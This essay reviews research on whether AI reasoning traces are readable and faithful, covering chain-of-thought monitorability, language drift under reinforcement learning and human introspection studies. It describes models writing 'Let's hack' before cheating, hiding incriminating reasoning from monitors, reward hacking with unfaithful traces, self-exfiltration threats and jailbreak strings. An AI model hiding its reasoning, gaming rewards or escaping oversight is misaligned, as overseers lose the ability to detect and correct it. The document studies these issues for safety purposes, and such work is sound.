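# Trade-offs between human-interpretable and computationally faithful reasoning in AI systems

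## What readable reasoning and faithful reasoning mean

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer a question. The text often reads like a person thinking aloud, and people use it to check answers, trace errors and watch for misbehaviour. However, the text may not match the computation that produced the answer. Developers can train a system so that its reasoning resembles human thought, or they can leave the reasoning in whatever form the computation takes and look for an accurate way to report it. How far these aims conflict depends on what "readable" and "faithful" mean, and researchers use "faithful" in several senses.

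### How a language model comes to write reasoning

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token in the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing a paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds.

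Written reasoning is the text a model produces in this way before its answer. Other names for it are chain of thought, reasoning trace and, among researchers who doubt that it is thought at all, intermediate tokens. A reasoning model is a language model whose training has led it to write such text at length. Because every token goes back in as input, the text can work as a scratchpad: an intermediate sum written down in one round is there to use in all the later ones. But the answer depends on the question too. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the process as two draws, a reasoning text r given the question x, and then an answer y given both:

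r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

Most of the difficulty comes from the x in the second expression, because the model may reach y directly from the question instead of through r. It can do this by latent reasoning, meaning intermediate steps that stay in vectors and never become words. The written text can then be a post-hoc explanation, one that justifies an answer already settled, even though the text appears before the answer.

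Developers first train a model at length to predict ordinary writing, then use two methods that shape its reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example texts and adjust the model until it gives them high probability. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes each example as a prompt, reasoning and an answer. The training error covers every token of the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model learns the style of the examples. If people wrote them, the model's reasoning will tend to read like a person's.

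Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers and takes no account of the reasoning. In the simplest version, which Sullivan and Koller analyse, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The quantity that training raises is then the probability of the right answer, added up over every reasoning text z the model might have written:

π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) · π(z | x), summed over all z

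A lucid argument and a string of gibberish count the same here if they lead to the right answer equally often.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes such a run in full. An experimental model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, and all follow the required format, the four score about +1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58. The update then makes all the tokens in an attempt, including the reasoning, more or less probable together. The only constraints on the reasoning were a weak penalty for departing from a recent copy of the model and a requirement that it appear between two markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English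 with Chinese. To fix these problems in the successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI combined both training methods and began with thousands of examples in a conversational, humanlike style.

This movement of written reasoning away from ordinary human language during training is called language drift. It can be hard to spot when the words are still English but one of them now refers to something different. Sullivan and Koller trained a small model on school word problems using only outcome rewards, and in one solution it wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming the dog.

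### Plausibility, faithfulness and legibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work relies on. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning, and it may affect how the defendant is treated. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. A clumsy explanation would at least have made the judge wary.

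An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and discount the others. They would get better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which is called appropriate reliance, although the highlights bear no relation to how the system reached its answers. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want no human judgement in tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by reading an explanation whether it was true of the model would already understand the model.

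They also expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, and called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a faithful account as a correct causal abstraction, which is a simpler model of the computation that keeps the causally important factors and their relations and may leave out the rest. They break this definition into four conditions.

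- The steps must matter, so that negating one would change the answer.
- The answer must depend on the steps and not on something else.
- The account must include every critical cause.
- The reasoning should be sound.

Soundness is an odd item in the list, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would itself be unsound, and Barez and colleagues concede that it is not a strict requirement. The condition about critical causes is the contested one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a compressed account in words cannot mention every influence, so an omission may mean the account is incomplete rather than false. That seems right for minor influences but is less persuasive when the omitted influence decided the answer.

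Legibility is a separate property. A text is legible if a person, or another model standing in for one, can read and follow it. An invented example shows how legibility and faithfulness combine. Suppose a model must say whether 9 divides 7,326, and inspection of its layers has established that it reaches "yes" by adding the digits (7 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 18) and checking that 18 is a multiple of 9. Before answering, it might write any of four things.

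| Text before the answer | Legible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The digits add up to 18, and 9 divides 18. | Yes | Yes |
| 9 × 814 = 7,326, so nothing is left over. | Yes | No |
| vask 7 3 2 6, 18, ond | No | Yes |
| tolm 7326, 814, ond | No | No |

The multiplication is correct, and many readers would find it the better proof, but it is unfaithful because the model did not reach its answer that way. In the private code, "vask" always means adding digits, "tolm" means dividing by nine and "ond" means finding no remainder. The "vask" line therefore translates to the sentence about digits, while the "tolm" line describes a division that the model never performed.

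*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation, scoring legibility and coverage independently from 0 to 4. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A text in a foreign language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if an expert finds every step there after translating it. High coverage does not make a text faithful, since the multiplication above would also score 4 for coverage.

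A faithful account can also mislead readers who misinterpret it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied systems in which one component selects words from a document and another classifies the document from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful record of the classifier's input. But the selector could determine the class itself and signal it through its selection, for instance by choosing words near the start for one class and near the end for another. When Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate program only the positions of the selected words, it predicted the systems' decisions on a four-way news task 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. This result is consistent with such a code but does not prove that the systems used one. Readers are misled because they assume the words were chosen as a person would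 choose them, which is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits or mental states to a system that is not human.

### A true account, or an untouched computation

"Faithful" also covers two different requirements. One is that an account of the model's reasoning accurately describe its computation. The other is that the computation keep the form that training gave it, whether or not it resembles human thought.

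Suppose a developer discovers that the model in the example writes about multiplication while adding digits. The developer could correct the account by rewriting it to describe adding digits. Retraining the model until it divides by nine would also make the original account true, but by changing the computation instead of the text.

An accurate summary of a model's reasoning in human terms can satisfy the demand for a true account, because Barez and colleagues do not require a text to put every internal step into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat the problem as communication between parties with different concepts. They cite work in which researchers extracted chess concepts that human players lacked from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, without needing to change AlphaZero. Hewitt and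 colleagues accept that ordinary words could probably describe any machine concept, but the description might be too long to be useful, so they propose coining new words. Barez and colleagues add another limit to translation, which is that a model computes along many paths at once, while a sentence can describe only one.

The demand for native form concerns how the model computes, so no translation of the computation afterwards can satisfy it. If training has already pushed the computation into human steps, reporting those steps accurately does not change that. A developer can also leave the computation alone and have no account of it. The usual reason for wanting native form is performance. DeepSeek-AI skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

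Written reasoning complicates this because it is both an account of the computation and part of it. Its tokens feed into everything that follows, so a rule about wording also affects the computation. When DeepSeek-AI later rewarded the model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. Using a second program to paraphrase the finished text for readers would have no such effect.

### What studies measure under the name

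Published results on "faithfulness" rest on at least three kinds of measurement.

Some studies measure faithfulness by asking people to rate it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had participants rate whether a reasoning text had major gaps and whether it agreed with the facts supplied, and reported both ratings under "faithfulness". They specified that they meant faithfulness to the context, but neither rating measures whether the text reflects the model's computation. *R2IF* (2026) reports a faithfulness score of 4.775 from eight evaluators, against 2.775 for the untrained model. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) asks annotators to score from 1 to 5 how well highlighted words reflect what probably influenced a prediction, which annotators can only guess. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, all of these ratings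 measure plausibility.

Other studies measure the causal effect of the text on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes information passing from prompt P through reasoning C to answer A, and sets three conditions. The reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. It is necessary if altering it changes the answer. The multiplication text is sufficient because anyone can infer "yes" from it, but it is not necessary if the model would answer "yes" with any other text in its place. A text can meet all three conditions and still not mean what it appears to mean, as the example of the dog and its grooming shows. Hint tests, which plant a clue in the prompt and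 check whether the reasoning mentions it, also belong to this group of studies.

The third approach compares the text with the model's internal states. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) require that the internal activity encode the content of a reasoning step and that this encoding help to cause the output. This approach comes closest of the three to the definition, but it can cover only internal signals that researchers know how to find.

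Papers use "faithfulness" for all of these, and their results disagree, so a faithfulness percentage means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Jia and colleagues applied two measures of necessity to the same pair of models and got opposite rankings. Sun trained models to do better on one test of faithfulness and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to other tests. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three figures for DeepSeek-R1, 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%, and treats them as measurements of different things.

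Monitorability differs from all three. It is how well an observer can detect some property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes, so it depends on the observer and the property. Two experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that monitorability and faithfulness can each occur without the other. In one, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. Suppressing an internal signal tied to its stated reasoning changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random signals were suppressed. This is borderline evidence that the stated reasoning reflected part of what produced the verdict. A jury of three other language models then graded the analyses, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its grades were exactly right for only 42% of the analyses, whereas calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The jury unanimously passed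 one coherent account of a memory error that could not occur, so observers may find reasoning convincing and still miss its errors.

In the other experiment, the prompt included a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases by whether the model had adopted that answer. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success is not evidence about the reasoning.

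A strong causal effect does not guarantee monitorability either, since a text in private code may determine every answer without an observer being able to understand it. Monitorability depends on the property being monitored as much as on the observer. A monitor that only has to catch wrong answers would do well with the unfaithful multiplication text, because anyone can work out 9 × 814, but one that has to identify the model's method would be misled every time.

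## The arguments for and against humanlike machine reasoning

The main argument for humanlike machine reasoning is that people can monitor it. If a system must reason in words before it can do serious harm, someone who reads the words may be able to stop it. Critics answer that the words only resemble thought, that the resemblance misleads people, and that a machine should not have to work in a human format.

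### The case for preserving readable reasoning

About forty researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper makes the argument from monitoring, which is roughly as follows.

1. Language models learn from human text, so by default they use written reasoning much as people use language, and people can follow it.
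2. On hard enough tasks a model must use written reasoning as working memory, because it cannot reach the answer otherwise.
3. The most serious harms, such as sabotage or a system copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require hard reasoning.
4. Someone who reads the reasoning therefore has a fair chance of catching preparations for such harms.
5. Some training methods and new designs could destroy this chance, so developers should measure monitorability and weigh it when they decide what to train and release.

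The claim about working memory is based on how the transformer works, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Within one pass through the model's layers, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which the next pass takes as input. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each layer can do one step that depends on the step before. A problem with 200 dependent steps then needs at least four passes, with at least three tokens to carry results from one pass to the next.

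This argument shows that a model must write something on long problems, but not that anyone can read it, since a private code would carry the results equally well. Korbak and colleagues attribute readability to habits that models acquire from human text, and they accept that further training could change those habits. They also point out that models often write out their reasoning when the task does not require it. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so, but it is unclear how often they needed to reason in writing and how often they did it from habit.

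Even on a hard task, a model could write out the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part within its layers. As models manage more steps in a single round, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues concede both points and leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Their argument therefore supports treating incriminating text as useful evidence of misbehaviour, but innocent text as only weak evidence of safety. They recommend monitoring in addition to other safeguards, not as a replacement for them.

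They do not propose training the reasoning text to look more human. Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not grade the reasoning, so it may reveal things that training discourages in a final answer, such as an intention to cheat. Rewarding the reasoning for being short, inoffensive or in a certain style could make it less revealing. For the same reason, they make no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users might report problems, but companies would feel pressure to make the text look safe. They also do not think monitorability should always take priority. If supervising the reasoning directly made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, they think a developer might reasonably accept that trade-off.

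The reader could also be an AI. Emmons and colleagues suggest studying whether AI monitors can understand reasoning that people cannot. If they can, monitoring would require only that some trustworthy reader can follow the text, which is a weaker condition than resemblance to human thought.

### The case against reading the text as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, think that treating a model's intermediate text as humanlike reasoning gives it too much credit. They argue that training rewards right answers but does not guarantee that the reasoning before them is sound. In their maze and question-answering experiments, models often reached right answers after invalid reasoning. In another of their studies, people trusted answers more when they saw reasoning, whether or not the answers were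 right. They conclude that users should ignore the apparent meaning of the text and check the answer itself, and that developers should let training find whatever tokens produce the most right answers.

DeepSeek-AI reported as an impressive result that an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "aha" partway through a solution. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a language model has no such internal state to change. The round of computation after "aha" differs from the one before it only in having one more token of input.

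That is a good reason not to take "aha" at face value, but it does not show that the word is meaningless. Each round has access to the same vectors for all the earlier tokens. If those vectors already encoded an error in the third line of the solution, every later round could use that information, and it could have made "aha" a likely next word. The word could equally be a habit copied from human text. The transformer's design does not settle the matter, but researchers could look for a change in the vectors before the word appears, or delete the word and see whether the rest of the solution changes.

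Instead of thoughts, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the tokens as learned additions to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes the model more likely to solve it:

P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone)

Training a reasoning model then amounts to learning a function, A = f(T, model), that produces a helpful addition A to the prompt for each task T. This definition does not require the addition to make sense to a person, and unreadable additions can have strong effects. For example, attackers have found meaningless strings that, when added to a prompt, get models to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

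Kambhampati and colleagues call this idea speculative. It does show that the text's usefulness is weak evidence that the text is the reasoning. However, adding a correct intermediate sum also makes success more likely. The inequality holds whether the tokens help through their ordinary meaning or in some other way, so it cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities. An experiment that changed the text's meaning while keeping its length and style could distinguish them.

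The objection to a humanlike format is that making reasoning readable may worsen a model's performance. Kambhampati and colleagues say that DeepSeek-AI lost accuracy when it retrained R1-Zero on curated English examples, and that nobody measured any gain in the validity of the reasoning. They also cite early evidence that models can do better by reasoning in vectors that correspond to no word. However, DeepSeek-AI described the loss from its separate reward for keeping to one language as slight.

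Checking the answer works well for a mathematics problem or a program that comes with tests. It helps less with an agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or sending messages, because the agent may do damage before anyone checks the result. Kambhampati and colleagues treat an agent's instructions to outside tools as a separate case. Some of these instructions are irreversible, and they must be in a form the tools can process, so an observer can read them without assuming anything about the model's thoughts. Korbak and colleagues cite work suggesting that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read the reasoning as well as the actions.

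Kambhampati and colleagues note that people who believe in monitorability call it fragile and ask companies to protect it, which they take as a sign that it may be illusory. But monitorability that depends on how developers train a model can be real for as long as the training stays the same. Kambhampati and colleagues do accept that people can sometimes find meaning in the reasoning text. They attribute this to the human writing in the training data and think it may fade as developers use more outcome-based training. Korbak and colleagues worry about the same change, and both groups see a danger in training reasoning to look good.

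The two sides disagree partly because they have different readers in mind. Kambhampati and colleagues are concerned with a user who must decide whether an answer is right, and Korbak and colleagues with a developer looking for misconduct. The developer could still spot an attempt to cheat even if the reasoning is almost no help to the user in judging the answer.

### Written reasoning as stored state

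In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) try to explain how text can help produce an answer without showing how it was reached. They imagine a person whose memory resets every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and do much of the work mentally without recording it. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

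In their notation, Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding a token to the end:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The text is the state of the computation, meaning the stored information that the next round needs. It can serve that purpose without describing the earlier computation.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems in which each number is a sum of products of earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can compute the next number as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. It needs all five numbers, but a reader who sees only the numbers learns nothing about the multiplying and adding. The written numbers might not even be the ones the program uses in its calculation. A program that adds 10 whenever it writes a number and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still compute 42.

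Levy and colleagues conclude that if text must be faithful, the same tokens must both store what the model needs next and describe how the model is working. The best form for storage might be repetitive or opaque to people, while a tidy English narrative might omit something the computation needs. Levy and colleagues leave open whether one sequence of tokens can serve both purposes well.

The Catalan example shows that stored state can mislead a reader, but not that a language model's written reasoning usually does. Levy and colleagues go further than their framework allows when they state without qualification that the tokens are not a faithful explanation. They also give a reason why the gap between the tokens and a faithful explanation might be small. After so much training on human text, ordinary words may be the easiest way for a model to store its state, because a private code would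 take extra computation to write and read. Korbak and colleagues are relying on much the same possibility. If they are right, written reasoning is like the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, which is an incomplete explanation but accurate in what it does show, and often enough for an observer to see what the program is calculating.

### Three hypotheses about where reasoning happens

Asking a model to reason step by step gives it a meaningful text to work from, but at the same time it changes the path of the model's internal states and increases the amount of computation. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates these effects and bases a hypothesis on each.

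| Hypothesis | What does most of the work | What should happen if it is right | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | The path of internal states | Altering internal states changes the reasoning even when the text is missing or misleading | Internal states can indicate whether an answer will be right before the text gets there |
| H2 | The meaning of the written text | Changing a step in the text changes the answer, and equally long text without that meaning does not help | Some systems make the answer depend on written steps, for example by passing them to a solver program |
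| H0 | The amount of computation | Any method that adds the same amount of computation brings about the same gain | On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens keep much of the benefit |

Wang favours H1 as a working assumption but says that repeated experiments would overturn it if, with equal amounts of computation, changes to the text had more effect than changes to internal states. Finding that extra computation alone recovered the gains would also overturn H1.

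Wang also compared methods of each kind on three models, using the same amount of computation, and found that the best kind depended on the task. On school mathematics problems, methods that work on internal states scored 1.9 points above the runner-up. Methods based on visible text led by 2.3 points on questions that require combining several documents, and extra sampling and search led by 3.4 points on a set of harder mathematics problems. There was no clear winner on programming. In a more direct test, Wang corrupted either the text or the relevant internal states while preserving the other. Preserving the internal states gave 4.9 points higher accuracy on the school problems, while preserving the text gave 1.9 points higher accuracy on the document questions.

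These margins are small. Wang also made a visible plan one of the criteria for success on the document task, which almost guaranteed a result that favoured the text. The result is still useful in practice, because it suggests that developers can make written reasoning matter by building systems whose answers depend on it.

The results do not refute Korbak and colleagues, who claim that text is necessary only on hard tasks. Extra computation did better on the harder mathematics problems, but it may have involved text, since one common way of adding computation is to have the model write many solutions and take the most frequent answer. For very long chains of steps, H1 and H2 are also no longer clearly opposed, because the path of internal states must pass through written tokens, and the question becomes whether those tokens carry information through their ordinary meaning.

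### Concepts that have no human word

Even if a model's words accurately express its concepts, they might mislead people whose concepts differ. Hewitt and colleagues want to address this problem with new words. One of their examples comes from a 2016 game of Go, in which the program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move against the champion Lee Sedol. They suggest that the move reflected a general pattern that people don't yet understand.

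They also warn that familiar words make researchers more likely to see what they hope to see. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", would have reminded them that the machine's concept might differ from the human one. The same caution applies to a model's written reasoning, where a word like "safe" may correspond to something other than what a reader means by it.

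One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems that surpass people are likely to widen the gap, because people do not yet know how to do what those systems do. This argument is most persuasive for programs such as AlphaGo and less so for language models working on ordinary problems, since they learned most of their concepts from human writing.

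Researchers tested whether new words are feasible by adding single words to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma model and training only the vector for each word. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 without any new word in the prompt, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7. It had only about a 20% chance of finding a target number in 100 guesses, while random guessing would have a 69% chance in ten. Adding a new word that stood for variety to the prompt made the guesses much more varied.

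That word conveys a human concept to the machine. Another word did the reverse and stood for whatever Gemma itself rated as a good answer. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers that were "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 to answers that were "extremely not". When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, "extremely not" good produced a refusal, which fits the fact that refusals were often the answers Gemma scored lowest. The difference in scores is modest, and one word for a model's preferences among answers is far from a vocabulary for its reasoning. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness, and they judge a word by whether people can do something useful with it. Their proposal does show that developers are not limited to ordinary English or an unreadable code.

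### How accurately people explain themselves

Reasoning like a human would make an AI system's account of its reasoning faithful only if people described their own reasoning accurately. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, found that they often don't. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

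In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which hinted at later answers. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Such hints raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

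Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by reasoning about what would plausibly have caused it, just as an outsider would. In a supporting experiment, removing certain passages from an extract of a novel made no detectable difference to its emotional impact, yet most people who had read those passages said the passages had affected them. People who had read the shortened version predicted nearly the same effects, so both groups seem to have relied on the same common-sense theory. On this view, people are sometimes right about their reasons, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

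The studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Participants who cited a reason other than position may have been right that it mattered more, and some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Stranger than Fiction* also raises the possibility that some people take "why?" as a request to justify a choice rather than identify its causes. These objections apply less easily to later experiments. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes studies in which researchers secretly switched the photograph of a face that a participant had chosen, and many participants then justified a choice they had not made. When researchers altered people's answers to a survey on moral questions, their attitudes shifted to match the altered answers, and the shift lasted. An inaccurate account can therefore influence later thinking, much as a model's written reasoning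 influences its later tokens whether or not that reasoning is faithful.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that accuracy depends on what people report and when. People who think aloud during a task can reliably report the information they are attending to. They make errors when asked about something they never attended to, because they must infer an answer. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that Nisbett and Wilson themselves distinguished reports of why people think something, which are often wrong, from reports of what they are thinking.

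More recent evidence is more favorable to human self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine features, then reported how much each feature had influenced them. Their reports agreed well with the weights a statistical model inferred from their choices, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. They were less accurate about the method they had used to combine the features. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices described the process less accurately than the participant did, which suggests that participants had some direct access to it.

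A model writes its reasoning before it answers, much as people think aloud while working on a problem. The comparison is reasonable for a long problem, where the model uses the text as working memory and needs the information it writes. On a problem the model could answer at once, the text may be closer to the explanations people gave for choosing stockings, even though it comes before the answer. Ericsson and Simon also found that putting thoughts into words changes the thinking only when people are asked for information they would not otherwise attend to. Requiring a model to justify itself in a particular form might likewise change the computation it was supposed to report.

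Humanlike wording alone therefore cannot make a model's explanations faithful. Human text contains many inaccurate explanations like those Nisbett and Wilson collected, and a model that imitated it perfectly would reproduce the errors. Morris and colleagues give reason to think that people who describe their reasoning accurately have some access to the process, but a model does not gain that access by copying their wording.

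### Which disagreements are empirical

Several of these disputes are about questions that researchers can test. They can measure what a model solves without written reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues recommend, to learn how hard a task must be before the model needs it. They can also measure whether words in the reasoning keep their ordinary meanings as outcome-based training increases, how much a readable format reduces accuracy, and whether seeing the reasoning helps people reject wrong answers. The results may well differ between models and tasks, so a single experiment is unlikely to prove either side right.

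Experiments would not settle other disagreements. Whether the tokens should be called "thinking" depends partly on what the word means, although researchers can measure how the label affects users. Wang's advice to study internal states by default is a research strategy, which people may judge by how productive it proves. How much accuracy to give up for reasoning that others can inspect depends on how much harm an undetected failure would do, and to whom. Korbak and colleagues would have developers make that judgement case by case. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to give up any accuracy, largely because they doubt that the text reveals much, and evidence could change their minds.

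## What can be proved about reward and readable reasoning

Defenders and critics of monitoring both expect outcome-based training to make written reasoning less like human language. In October 2026 Sullivan and Koller proved that outcome-based reinforcement learning allows unlimited language drift, that supervised fine-tuning does not, and that any limit on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. They take the third result to suggest that developers of the most advanced models cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. The proofs are sound, but this conclusion relies on a definition of drift that covers much more than whether people can read the text.

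### How to measure drift

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human language to the model compares how likely people and the model are to write each possible combination of reasoning and answer for a given question. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of the human probability to the model's, with each combination weighted by how often people write it. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and very large if the model almost never writes something that people write fairly often.

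Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as the average of this quantity over the questions people ask:

LD(π) = E [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

The sum is over every reasoning text z and answer y, E is the average over questions x, and P stands for human language. Nobody can compute P, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown.

Because of the weighting, texts that people never write increase drift only by leaving less probability for the texts people do write. For example, a model that imitated people perfectly half the time and wrote gibberish the other half would have a drift of ln 2, or about 0.69.

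### The three theorems

Sullivan and Koller represent a reinforcement learning run as any sequence of models in which expected reward never falls, and a fine-tuning run as any sequence in which error on the training examples never rises. They assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has a nonzero probability in human language, in the fine-tuning data and in each model.

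The proof that reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift starts with the reasoning text that people are least likely to write for each question. A hypothetical model always writes this text followed by the right answer, so it gets a perfect score. Blending more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but it shrinks the probability of every other text towards zero. Since people do write those other texts, drift grows without limit. The reward therefore does not prevent drift, though the proof does not show that any real training method would follow this path.

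For supervised fine-tuning, the proof splits drift into two parts. The first is the distance from human language to the training examples, which stays constant during training. The second depends on how far the model is from the examples. It is bounded because a model that gave almost no probability to texts common in the examples would have a very large training error, and the proof assumes the error never exceeds its starting value. Total drift is therefore bounded too.

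That ceiling may be too high to matter in practice. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. This ratio can be extremely large for texts that rarely appear in the data. The theorem would also hold for a model fine-tuned on examples in a private code, even though the model would learn the code. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

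The third theorem establishes the trade-off by showing that, whatever the cap on drift, a looser one allows a higher reward. To earn the highest possible reward, a model must always give the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so such a model's drift is infinite. Blending a little of this model into the best model within a cap raises the reward. The blend's drift must therefore exceed the cap, since otherwise the original model would not have been the best within it. But its drift is still finite, because the blend gives every answer some probability, so a looser cap would allow the blend.

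### Drift without any change in the reasoning

Drift in the third theorem does not have to come from the reasoning. Suppose a model writes exactly the reasoning texts that people write, equally often. Each question has two possible answers, and people choose the right one 60% of the time, whatever reasoning they have written. If the model chooses it with probability q, all the drift comes from the answers:

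LD = 0.6 · ln(0.6 / q) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / (1 − q))

| Model's chance of the right answer | Drift, from people to model | Divergence in the other direction, from model to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 2.09 | 0.50 |

The drift in the middle column grows because people still give the wrong answer 40% of the time, while the model almost never does. Each further tenfold cut in the model's error rate adds about 0.92 to the drift. A cap on drift would therefore limit accuracy, as the theorem implies, even though the model's reasoning is still entirely human. At 99% accuracy, this model has drifted further than the one that writes gibberish half the time.

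Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but insist that it still counts as language drift. They consider a task so hard that people's reasoning and answers are usually wrong. They infer that if a model kept writing that reasoning but began to give right answers, its words must have changed meaning.

This reply covers only part of the theorem's range, which also includes tasks that people get right 99% of the time, where a model could improve just by making fewer mistakes. Even on hard tasks, the words may have kept their meaning, because the model may have reached the answer without relying on them. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models on rewards that conflicted with the stated task. The reasoning mostly kept to the stated task while the outputs followed the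 reward. Such reasoning is a serious problem for a monitor because it is unfaithful, even though a person could read all of it.

A model could also solve a hard problem by writing a correct argument in plain English. People rarely write that argument, so by this definition the model has drifted far from human language, although its reasoning may be easier to follow than theirs. The theorem depends on comparing the model with everything people write, including their mistakes. If the model were compared only with human reasoning that ends in the right answer, it could copy that reasoning exactly and earn the full reward without drifting.

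The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. To keep a model close to a reference during training, developers usually penalize the divergence from the model to the reference, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In the example, that divergence levels off at about 0.51, so a cap of 0.52 would permit perfect accuracy. In general, a model that wrote only the human texts ending in the right answer would have a divergence of −ln(s), where s is the share of human attempts that succeed, so any cap above that value would not limit accuracy.

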